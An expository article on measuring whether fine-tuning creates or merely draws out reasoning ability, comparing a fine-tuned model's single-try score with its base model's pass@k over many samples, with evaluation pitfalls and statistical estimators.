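# Comparing fine-tuning gains with best-of-N sampling to test for latent reasoning ability

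## The question and the measurements it needs

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that follows and adapts the model to a narrower purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs. It often raises scores on reasoning tests by a wide margin, and researchers disagree about what such a rise means. Fine-tuning may have added an ability the model lacked, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let the model from before fine-tuning try each problem many times, count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and find how many attempts per problem it needs to match the fine-tuned model's score on a single try.

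In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on competition mathematics and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. After training, the share of correct attempts rose from 10.00% to 19.32%, and the score on an easier set, MATH-500, rose from 71.1% to 84.4%. The near-doubling on AIME could reflect newly learned mathematics, but the untrained model also found at least one right answer on 30.00% of the AIME problems when given 16 attempts at each. That result would fit a model that already had the ability but seldom used it, or one that sometimes reached a right answer by luck in 16 attempts.

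In this comparison, the base model is the exact checkpoint (the saved copy of a model's weights) from which the fine-tuning under test began. Many papers use "base model" only for a model that has just finished pre-training, but here it may already have had a good deal of fine-tuning, for instance to follow instructions.

### How a model answers, and how training changes the answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and each complete answer is called a sample. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely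 token, which is called greedy decoding. Many evaluators also set top-p, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. A response that reaches the token limit is cut off, usually before it gives an answer, and the grader marks it wrong.

On reasoning problems, most of the tokens a model generates form a chain of thought, the working it writes before its final answer. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one different word early on can lead two samples to quite different reasoning, and repeated attempts are useful mainly because of this variation.

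Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. When another model wrote the examples, the procedure goes by the name of distillation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took about 17,000 long chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 47.6% to 60.3%. (The base model here had already had instruction training, as its name indicates.)

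Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts instead of example responses. An automatic check assigns each attempt a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. Zhang and colleagues used this method.

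Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether training created a new ability or drew out an existing one. The example responses used in SFT may contain only what the base model could have written anyway, or they may come from a stronger model and add something new. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model mostly reweights its existing responses, but with search or tool use it may reach responses that were previously out of range. Li and Liu's test is whether the base model could practically have produced the behaviour before training, which has to be measured.

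### One try against many

The measurement depends on an oracle verifier, which can identify a passing sample whenever there is one because it uses the reference answer, a proof checker or a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct output). Oracle best-of-N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples passes this check.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the same quantity is better known as pass@k, with k = N. It is the probability, averaged over problems, that at least one of k independent samples passes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary single-try accuracy. The sampling curve plots pass@k against k, and evaluators estimate it from one large batch of samples per problem.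 The matching N is the smallest N at which the base model's pass@N reaches the fine-tuned model's pass@1.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, and included three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Suppose a test consisted of only these three problems, and further fine-tuning raised pass@1 to 0.60.

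| Samples (k) | Easy problem | Middling problem | Hard problem | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.311 | 0.010 | 0.437 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.729 | 0.034 | 0.588 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.039 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.798 |

The curve first reaches 0.60 at eight samples, so the matching N is 8. About four-fifths of the increase up to that point comes from the medium-difficulty problem; the easy one had little room to improve, and the hard one has barely improved. In the AIME case, the matching N must be from 2 to 16, since the base model scored below 19.32% with one sample and above it with sixteen.

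*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, calls pass@1 reliability, because it describes what a user who sees a single answer will get, and calls pass@k capability, or coverage. The labels are useful, but "reliability" is a little generous, since a model with a pass@1 of 60% may solve the same 60% of problems every time or may solve each problem in only 60% of attempts. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried a much stricter standard, which counts a problem as solved only if all 16 samples are correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.1% on the paper's mathematics benchmark with greedy decoding and 69.5% under the strict rule.

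### Who chooses the answer

Real problems usually come without an answer key, so in much of the literature "best-of-N" means drawing N samples and submitting the one that a reward model (a second model trained to score responses) picks. Another common method, majority voting, submits the most frequent final answer. Both can miss a correct sample. Yue and colleagues therefore prefer pass@k, because they want to measure what a model is able to solve rather than how useful it is in practice.

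The two kinds of best-of-N can give very different scores. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, a further fine-tuned Codex. It solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests selected the sample. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself gave 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single sample. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the oracle score from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting gains little because it will never select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples.

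So a base model that equals its fine-tuned version at N = 8 is no substitute for it in ordinary use, because it needed eight attempts and an answer key to match what the fine-tuned model did in one attempt without help. The exception is tasks that come with a way to check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with test suites attached, Brown and colleagues raised one model's score from 15.9% to 56% by allowing 250 attempts, and a user could in principle pick out a successful attempt with their own tests.

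### Latent within what budget?

It would be natural to call an ability latent if the base model *could* have produced the right answer. Unfortunately that condition is almost empty. The last step in a language model's calculation, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities and never gives a token exactly zero. Multiply those probabilities along a string and nearly any string comes out possible, including a correct proof that nobody has yet written. Brown and colleagues note that any model of this kind would solve everything with unlimited samples. Yue and colleagues add that one would not even need the model, because tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would stumble on the right reasoning eventually. (Top-p does set some probabilities to zero, which only goes to show how much "could" depends on the settings.)

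Calling an ability "latent" becomes a stretch long before the number of samples approaches infinity. Brown and colleagues sampled Pythia-160M, a tiny model by recent standards, 10,000 times on each MATH problem. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with all 10,000, but few people would conclude that it has a latent command of competition mathematics.

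A fixed number of samples can also detect some small success probabilities and miss others. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) shows that if a model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per attempt, it has a 0.92 probability of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If the probability per attempt is 0.0001, that falls to 0.025, so an evaluator who saw no success in 256 attempts could not tell the problem from an impossible one. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes the same general point about finite sampling, and adds that a solution found once in five attempts and one found once in 100,000 are both "already there" in a loose sense but pose very different problems for training.

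Latent ability must therefore mean an ability that the base model shows within a stated sampling budget but not reliably on one try. The number of samples is the main part of that budget. Li and Liu call the same idea "accessible support" and also define it relative to the decoding settings and the evaluation signal. Decoding settings matter because the same model may produce a correct answer at one temperature or token limit but not at another.

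### Where the metric came from

Pass@k began as a way to grade programs. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for translating pseudocode into code, and Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming tasks. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues had a practical interest in the measure because they saw drawing many samples and testing them as a rough stand-in for how a programmer writes, runs and fixes code.

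By 2024, Brown and colleagues had drawn up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage, their term for the oracle score, often rose smoothly across that range. To compare models from one family, they took the family's best pass@1 and calculated how many samples each of the other models needed to reach it. This number is the matching N, although they didn't call it that and used it to compare models of different sizes as well as models before and after training.

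In a short passage, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied the metric to fine-tuning. It compared an instruction-tuned mathematics model's scores on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. The paper took this to mean that the training had promoted correct responses already among the model's top few, without improving its fundamental capabilities. These results come from models long since superseded, and the *DeepSeekMath* remark rested on one model and two benchmarks. The definitions are still in use, and later, larger comparisons have not settled the argument over RLVR.

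### Why the answer matters

One use of base-model sampling is to forecast whether RLVR will help. RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has sampled one, so it has nothing to reinforce if the base model never succeeds within the training budget. Qu found this in small synthetic tasks, where models that reliably carried out every component step still failed to improve when complete solutions never appeared during training. Sampling the base model first takes little compute and can reveal this problem. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes choosing among SFT checkpoints by their pass@k at large k before reinforcement learning, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that scores after reinforcement learning generally rose with the starting model's pass@k.

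These are forecasts of an overall score, and predicting *which* problems will improve is much harder. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined eighteen training runs on two small base models, looking at problems that the base model rarely solved. Independent runs agreed closely on which of these problems improved, so the gains were predictable in principle. Yet the base model's own success rate correlated with the gains at only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other, and the best forecast from signals available before training captured 30% and 24% of the explainable variance.

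The other use is in judging what a model could do if someone misused it. Safety evaluators use elicitation to bring out a model's full abilities before deciding how dangerous it is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists drawing several responses and choosing the best among the standard techniques, and equates the gains from elicitation with those from five to twenty times more training compute. If the best of a modest number of samples matches a fine-tuned model's score, then testing the base model on single tries understates what a patient user could get from it, especially where the user can check the results, as with code that either runs or doesn't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could reach through fine-tuning, prompting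 or extra computation at the time of use, and says there is no clear point at which evaluators have done enough. A matching N at least allows two of those routes to be compared, since it is the number of checked attempts needed to reach the same score as a particular round of fine-tuning.

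## Setting up a fair comparison

Any setting that lowers one model's scores more than the other's shifts the matching N. Most known errors lower the base model's scores, which makes the matching N too large and makes the training seem to have added more than it did. A few errors have the opposite effect.

### The base checkpoint

Many released models were built from a series of earlier models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Yang tested, was made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Comparing AceReason with the distilled model shows what reinforcement learning added, while a comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B also includes the effect of distillation. Crediting that combined effect to reinforcement learning alone would greatly overstate its contribution, since Yue and colleagues found the distilled model's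 sampling curve well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout.

Even when it is clear which model the fine-tuned one was trained from, the choice between a pretrained and an instruction-tuned starting model affects what the comparison measures. Starting from a pretrained model shows what training added to pretraining alone, but such a model may continue the question instead of answering it, and the grader scores this the same as bad mathematics. An instruction-tuned model does answer, but some of the ability under investigation may have come from its instruction training. Yue and colleagues used pretrained models for mathematics. For programming and visual problems, they used models that had already had further training, because reinforcement learning applied directly to pretrained models tends to be unstable on those problems.

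The choice can change the conclusion. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* trained the same pre-training checkpoint in two ways and tested the results on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which the paper counts as an expansion of what the model could do. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened what the model already produced.

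A model labeled "pretrained" may already have seen the question-and-answer format. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 MATH questions with no surrounding instructions. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base mostly continued the text. They guess that Qwen's pre-training data included questions joined to their answers, which would make these models resemble instruction-tuned ones from the start.

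An evaluator can rarely spot a wrong checkpoint from test scores, so they have to check the training history. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, looked for pairs of public models that differed only in reinforcement learning, and had to reject twelve candidates.

### Prompts and answer format

Although base models are commonly given worked examples, Yue and colleagues left them out because they worried that examples would affect the reasoning itself. They gave the base and fine-tuned models the same zero-shot prompt (instructions and a question), usually the one used during reinforcement learning. The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough samples they still produced correct, readable answers.

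That is a reasonable defence when k is large. It is weaker for the matching N, because the base model needs more samples when the grader cannot parse some of its correct answers. In the earlier three-problem example, the matching N was 8. If the grader could parse only half of the base model's correct answers, the model's measured success probability on each problem would halve and the matching N would rise to 17, even though its mathematical ability would be unchanged.

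Prompts can lower scores by far more than that. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with greedy decoding. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 23.8% with four worked examples. With the template from the DeepSeek-R1 paper it averaged 0.0%, which can hardly reflect its mathematical ability. On MATH-500 alone, it scored 69.0% with only the question, 61.6% with the worked examples and 50.6% with Qwen's template. Few-shot prompts can therefore fix some formatting failures, but they are not reliably the best prompts for a base model.

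*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most of them reported base-model scores well below those from official or standardised evaluations. In several cases the trained model scored lower than its base model under a proper evaluation. One paper reported 49% for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, against 64.3% in a standardised test. A commenter objected that a better set-up might add the same fifteen points to the trained model. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest both models, but as far as they knew the trained weights had not been released. The objection seems right, because underestimating the base model's score leaves a claimed gain unproven but doesn't show that there was no gain.

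It is safest to run both models on the same small set of prompts, including the training prompt and a few-shot prompt. Comparing the models under one shared prompt isolates the effect of the changed weights under that prompt. To show whether training achieved more than better prompting could, the evaluator can also compare each model under its own best prompt, chosen on separate problems. Large score differences between prompts suggest that format is affecting the results. The evaluator should also print the full text the model receives, because chat templates can add instructions. Lyu's "plain" prompt contained no format instructions, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's default system message still included an instruction to put the final answer in a box.

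### Temperature and top-p

For their best-of-N comparisons, Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, while Yue and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.95. The temperatures are close, but the difference in top-p could matter a good deal. If the three most likely next tokens have probabilities 0.82, 0.10 and 0.05 after the temperature adjustment, the software always takes the first at a top-p of 0.8, but may take any of the three at 0.95. Li and colleagues' settings then cannot produce a solution that begins with the second token, however many samples they draw. Narrow settings like theirs avoid many unlikely and probably bad continuations, which may help when N is small, but they also make the samples more alike and can flatten the curve at larger N. A matching N from one study is therefore not directly comparable with one from the other.

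The best temperature also tends to rise with the number of samples. Codex did best at a temperature near 0.2 for pass@1 and near 0.8 for pass@100, according to *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026). The change comes from averaging over problems. For any single problem, the same temperature is best for any number of samples, because pass@k rises whenever the success probability p rises. But with many samples, the model solves the easy problems at almost any temperature, so the benchmark score depends on the hard ones. If a higher temperature gives hard problems a larger proportional benefit, the best temperature for the whole benchmark rises with k.

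A shared temperature is hard to choose because the comparison gives the fine-tuned model one sample and the base model N. A low temperature will tend to suit the fine-tuned model and a high one the base model. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how much using a single temperature reduces performance. They tested four models on three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best mixture of temperatures at some sampling budget, but choosing one temperature for each budget recovered most of the loss. A sampling curve drawn at one temperature therefore understates the base model's performance at some values of k, so estimates of the N it needs to match the fine-tuned model will tend to be too high.

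Yue and colleagues had some evidence for using the same temperature for both models. Their base model got worse at temperatures above 1.0, their trained model changed little, and 0.6 suited both. They also checked whether the trained model trailed at large k only because its samples had become too similar. They raised its temperature until its output entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over tokens) matched the base model's. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this required a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

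In another study, the choice of temperature decided the result. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. With all samples at one temperature, the base model never quite matched the trained one. When they pooled the base model's samples across several temperatures, each model missed three problems. But they ran the trained model only at a temperature of 1.4, so the comparison favoured the base model.

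Evaluators should tune each model's sampling settings separately, over the same range, and also report results at a shared setting. They must tune on problems outside the test, or their choice of settings will partly reflect chance. If the N needed to match the fine-tuned model changes sharply between neighbouring temperatures, a single value of N means little.

### Token limits

Yang's experiment shows how much the result can depend on the token limit. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. In the table, a positive difference means DeepScaleR was ahead. A crossover counts as supported if a confidence band over the whole curve shows DeepScaleR leading early and trailing later.

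| Token limit | Samples per problem | Base responses cut off | DeepScaleR responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 (points) | Difference at largest k (points) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 64 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 | none |
| 16k | 256 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 | visible at k = 27, unsupported |
| 32k | 64 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 | visible at k = 15, supported |

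The base model wrote longer responses, so the 8k limit hurt it more. Raising the limit to 32k removed about three-fifths of DeepScaleR's lead on a single try. It also changed the answer to the central question in the debate over RLVR, which is whether the base model overtakes the trained model given enough tries. The results at 8k showed no sign of this.

There are some complications. The number of samples was not the same at every limit, and half of the problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data. A repeat at 16k on 500 fresh problems showed no crossover at all. Yang therefore ran a further test at 32k on 1,060 competition problems with no such overlap, and again found a supported crossover. The limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's responses there, against 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. The crossover would stay supported even if as many as 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off responses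 would have ended correctly. (Such corrections would make DeepScaleR's deficit at large k bigger; what they put at risk is its lead at small k.)

A tight token limit can also penalise the fine-tuned model. On 542 programming problems, a limit of 2k tokens cut off 50% of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of those from two models trained by reinforcement learning. Both trained models scored below the base model on pass@k for every k up to 64, although they had beaten it on pass@1 with a limit of 8k tokens. Distillation on long chains of thought carries the same risk. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 such examples, the model's average response on AIME 2024 grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. A limit of 8k tokens would cut off a large share of those responses and make the matching N too small.

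Sometimes a higher limit doesn't help. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, failed to finish 78.4% of its responses at 8k and 76.9% at 32k, and its pass@1 was 4.3% at both limits. After reinforcement learning, only 2.1% of responses hit the 8k limit, and the trained model led at every k up to 128. Learning to stop presumably accounts for a good part of that gain. It helps users, but few people would call it reasoning. To separate learning to stop from better reasoning, an evaluator could also score the first complete answer in each response from both models.

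A short output limit uses much less compute, and it is the right choice if the question is about a product with the same limit. If the question is about ability, the limit should be high enough that raising it further doesn't improve either model's pass@1. A large difference between the two models' truncation rates is a warning sign that the limit is too low, and evaluators can record these rates without extra runs.

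### Overlap with training data

If test problems also appeared in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model may have memorised them, which would raise both its pass@1 and the matching N. If they appeared in the pre-training data, the base model's success rates rise instead and the matching N falls, so recall of a published answer may be mistaken for latent ability.

Yue and colleagues' training runs show how large the first effect can be. They split a set of olympiad-level problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and the base model scored about 10% on each part. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 42.5% on the training problems and 28.3% on the test problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the training score rose by 16.4 points and the test score by only 3.2. An evaluator who used the training problems would look for the N at which the base model reaches 42.5%,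 even though the trained model scores only 28.3% on new problems.

Excluding evaluation problems from the training pool by their position in the dataset can leave copies behind, because the same problem often appears twice. In a separate experiment, Yang excluded 500 evaluation problems this way, and a comparison of the texts still showed 28 overlaps. Removing them made little difference in that case.

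Pre-training overlap is harder to rule out, since few developers publish their data. The usual remedy is to test on problems that appeared after the base model's training ended. Failing that, a base model that does much better on old problems than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen some of the old ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 models were trained on question-and-answer text, so those models need extra care, though such training would not by itself mean that they had seen the test questions.

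### Verifiers that reject correct answers

An oracle verifier is given the correct answer but must still extract the model's answer from its output. Many mathematics prompts ask for the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that a program can easily locate. Training on such prompts teaches the model to use the box, so a verifier that checks only the box will record a gain even if the answers have not changed.

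Lyu measured this by scoring the same stored responses with different answer extractors (the part of the verifier that finds the answer). On 500 school science questions, reinforcement learning appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor read only the box. The gain was 9.8 points with an extractor that also accepted answers clearly stated in the text, and 1.0 with a third that recognised still more forms of answer. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when Lyu used the more tolerant extractor, so 82% of the original gain came from format. The estimate was 77% when independent language models read a sample of the responses.

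The effect varies a lot. On the free-form maths problems in MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models in each pair already boxed nearly all their answers, and almost none of the gain came from format. Format also accounted for only about 2% of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair. Lyu's tests used one greedy response per question, so they do not show how much false rejections would change the N at which the base model matches the fine-tuned one. The base model will need more samples if it uses the expected format only some of the time, and no number of samples will be enough if it never does.

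A verifier can also reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected form, such as a fraction where the key has a decimal, or because of software limits. Yang's verifier checked whether two expressions were algebraically equal, but counted an answer as wrong if the check took more than five seconds. The simplest diagnostic is to compare the share of each model's responses in which the extractor finds any answer. If the shares differ, a second extractor can be used to rescore the stored responses without new sampling. Where answers are easy to guess, as in multiple choice, a more tolerant verifier will also accept more lucky guesses.

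### Problems of useful difficulty

A benchmark that clearly separates two models at pass@1 can be nearly useless for comparing them at large k, where both solve almost every problem. On MATH-500, Yue and colleagues' base model scored 34.5% at pass@1, while six versions trained with different algorithms scored 73.5% to 75.6%. At pass@256, the base model scored 96.2% and the trained versions scored 96.4% to 97.4%, so the best trained version solved only six more of the 500 problems than the base model.

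At the opposite extreme, Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of OlympiadBench with eight samples per problem in Li and colleagues' tests, and fine-tuning improved its single-try score only slightly. Because the gain was so small, a few lucky answers could considerably change the N at which best-of-N sampling matches the fine-tuned model.

To judge whether the difficulty is right, Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness as H = −1/ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to 1/p, the average number of attempts needed for one success. With k samples, an extra sample helps most on problems whose hardness equals k. Much easier problems already have a correct sample, and much harder ones will probably fail anyway. The benefit stays above roughly a third of its maximum when k is between 0.16 and 3.15 times H. For a matching N near 8, the useful problems are therefore those that the base model solves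 on roughly 2% to 33% of attempts. The medium-difficulty problem in the three-problem example, at 17%, falls within this range, which is why it affected the comparison most. A small pilot run will show whether a benchmark has enough problems in this range, though the evaluator should choose the range before seeing the fine-tuned model's results.

### What to fix and report

An evaluator should settle the following before the main run and publish them with the result:

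- the exact version of both checkpoints, and every round of training that separates them
- the complete prompt for each model, including its chat template, system message and any worked examples, with scores for at least one alternative prompt
- the temperature, top-p and number of samples for each model, and, if these were tuned, the values tried and the problems used to choose them
- the token limit, and the share of each model's responses that reached it
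- the verifier's version and time limit, and the share of each model's responses in which it found an answer
- where the problems came from, when they became public, and how the evaluator searched for overlap with the fine-tuning data
- the number of problems, and how the base model's success rates are spread across them
- the stored responses themselves, so that others can rescore them

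## Computing the sampling curve, the matching N and their uncertainty

After grading the stored responses, the evaluator counts the samples drawn (n) and the samples that passed (c) for each model on each problem. The evaluator uses these counts to compute the sampling curve, the matching N and the intervals around them.

### From counts to pass@k

Pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k], where p is a problem's true success rate and E is the average over problems. Since p is unknown, it has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues found that replacing p with the observed success rate, c/n, gives results that are consistently too low. Pass@k rises steeply at small p and then levels off, so overestimating p raises pass@k less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For example, with k = 16 and a true p of 0.05, the correct value is 0.56. Estimates of 0.08 and 0.02 for p would give 0.74 and 0.28,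 which average only 0.51.

Their own estimator never uses a guess at p. It imagines picking k of the n stored samples at random, without putting any back, and works out how likely the pick is to contain at least one correct sample:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every group of k samples, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a correct sample and the estimate is 1.

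The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over repeated experiments. Any particular k of the n samples are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of such groups in which every attempt fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also starts with a random group of samples and derives the estimator's full distribution and variance for a finite number of samples.

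Suppose a model gets 3 of 128 samples right, and the evaluator wants pass@16. Computing the two binomial coefficients directly involves enormous numbers, which can overflow when n is in the thousands. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware-design code, gives a short routine that multiplies one fraction per correct sample instead. In this case there are three:

(112/128) × (111/127) × (110/126) = 0.668

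The first fraction is the chance that a given correct sample is among the 112 left out of the group of 16. The second and third are the chances that each of the other two correct samples is also left out, given that the ones before it were. So a group of 16 misses all three correct samples with probability 0.668, and the estimate of pass@16 is 0.332. Putting 3/128 into the simple formula gives 0.316.

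The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all problems. One batch of 128 samples per problem is enough to compute the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 128.

### Why the far end of the curve is noisy

If a problem has exactly one correct sample, the estimator reduces to k/n. With 128 samples, a single success gives that problem an estimated pass@1 of about 0.008, a pass@64 of 0.5 and a pass@128 of 1. When k equals n, there is only one possible group of k samples, so the estimate is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise.

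Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that the variance of the estimated curve is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For a problem with p = 0.01 and n = 128 samples, the standard deviation is 0.009 at k = 1 and 0.45 at k = 128. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise, but the estimate remains much less certain at k = n than at k = 1.

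Drawing more samples than the largest k of interest makes the pass@k estimate much less noisy. For the same problem, the standard deviation of the pass@64 estimate is 0.50 with 64 samples and 0.32 with 128.

The height of the curve at large k also depends heavily on the problems where the noise is worst. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proves that pass@k is a weighted average, over all possible success rates, of the share of problems that a model solves at or above each rate. As k grows, the weight shifts towards success rates near zero. At k = 128, half of the weight is on success rates below 0.54%. A model with a success rate that low would be expected to produce fewer than one correct answer in 128 samples, so 128 samples measure that rate poorly.

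Papers often extend the curve to k = n regardless. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, drew 256 samples per problem, reported pass@k up to k = 256, and gave the spread of the trained models' scores over three training seeds (repeats of the training with different random numbers). That spread helps in judging whether a training method works consistently, but it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The base model has no training seeds to vary, so it gets no error bar.

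### Going beyond the number of samples

Measuring a curve up to k = 16 or 64 and extrapolating it takes less compute than sampling at larger k, but the result can be unreliable. The most common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues list several objections to this. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and have equal variance, but the points on the curve come from the same samples and their variances differ. The curve may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k larger than those measured. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

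They instead model how the success probability varies across a benchmark's problems, rather than modelling the curve itself. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then compute pass@k for the fitted distribution at any k. They also allocate samples unevenly, always giving the next one to the problem with the fewest successes so far (and, among ties, the fewest attempts), because easy problems provide almost no information about pass@k at large k. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 real samples per problem on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking tasks. Their method's forecasts came closest to the measured values across the models and datasets tested.

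Good forecasts on three kinds of task don't guarantee a good one on the next. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n samples per problem generally do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited problems. No fitting method can remove this limit, because two benchmarks with different mixes of success probabilities can produce exactly the same distribution of success counts out of n. An evaluator could not tell them apart, even though their pass@k curves differ beyond n.

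To see how much this matters, they used the 10,000 samples per problem released by Brown and colleagues to work out what an evaluator with fewer samples could have concluded. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@1000 was 93.3%. The counts from 16 samples per problem would have been compatible with a pass@1000 anywhere from 83.2% to 99.9%. With 64 samples per problem, the range shrank to between 93.2% and 93.4%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of problems, so a real evaluation would also have ordinary sampling error.

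The beta model's forecasts were reasonably good on MATH but poor on GSM8K. Fitted to counts from 64 samples, it predicted that Llama-3-8B-Instruct would fail 8.7% of the MATH problems at k = 1000, against a measured value of about 6.6%. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, when the true figure was about 0.2%. The GSM8K error came from one of the 127 problems, which Llama solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth distribution cannot capture such an outlier. Singh and Singh do not reject these forecasts, but want evaluators to label them as dependent on the statistical model and report them separately from direct measurements.

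Yang showed the same limit when statistical models fitted to 256 samples per problem predicted the wrong winner at k = 4,096 for two of five trained models. 256 samples are rarely enough to distinguish a success probability of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but over 4,096 attempts the first gives a 98% chance of at least one success and the second gives 4%.

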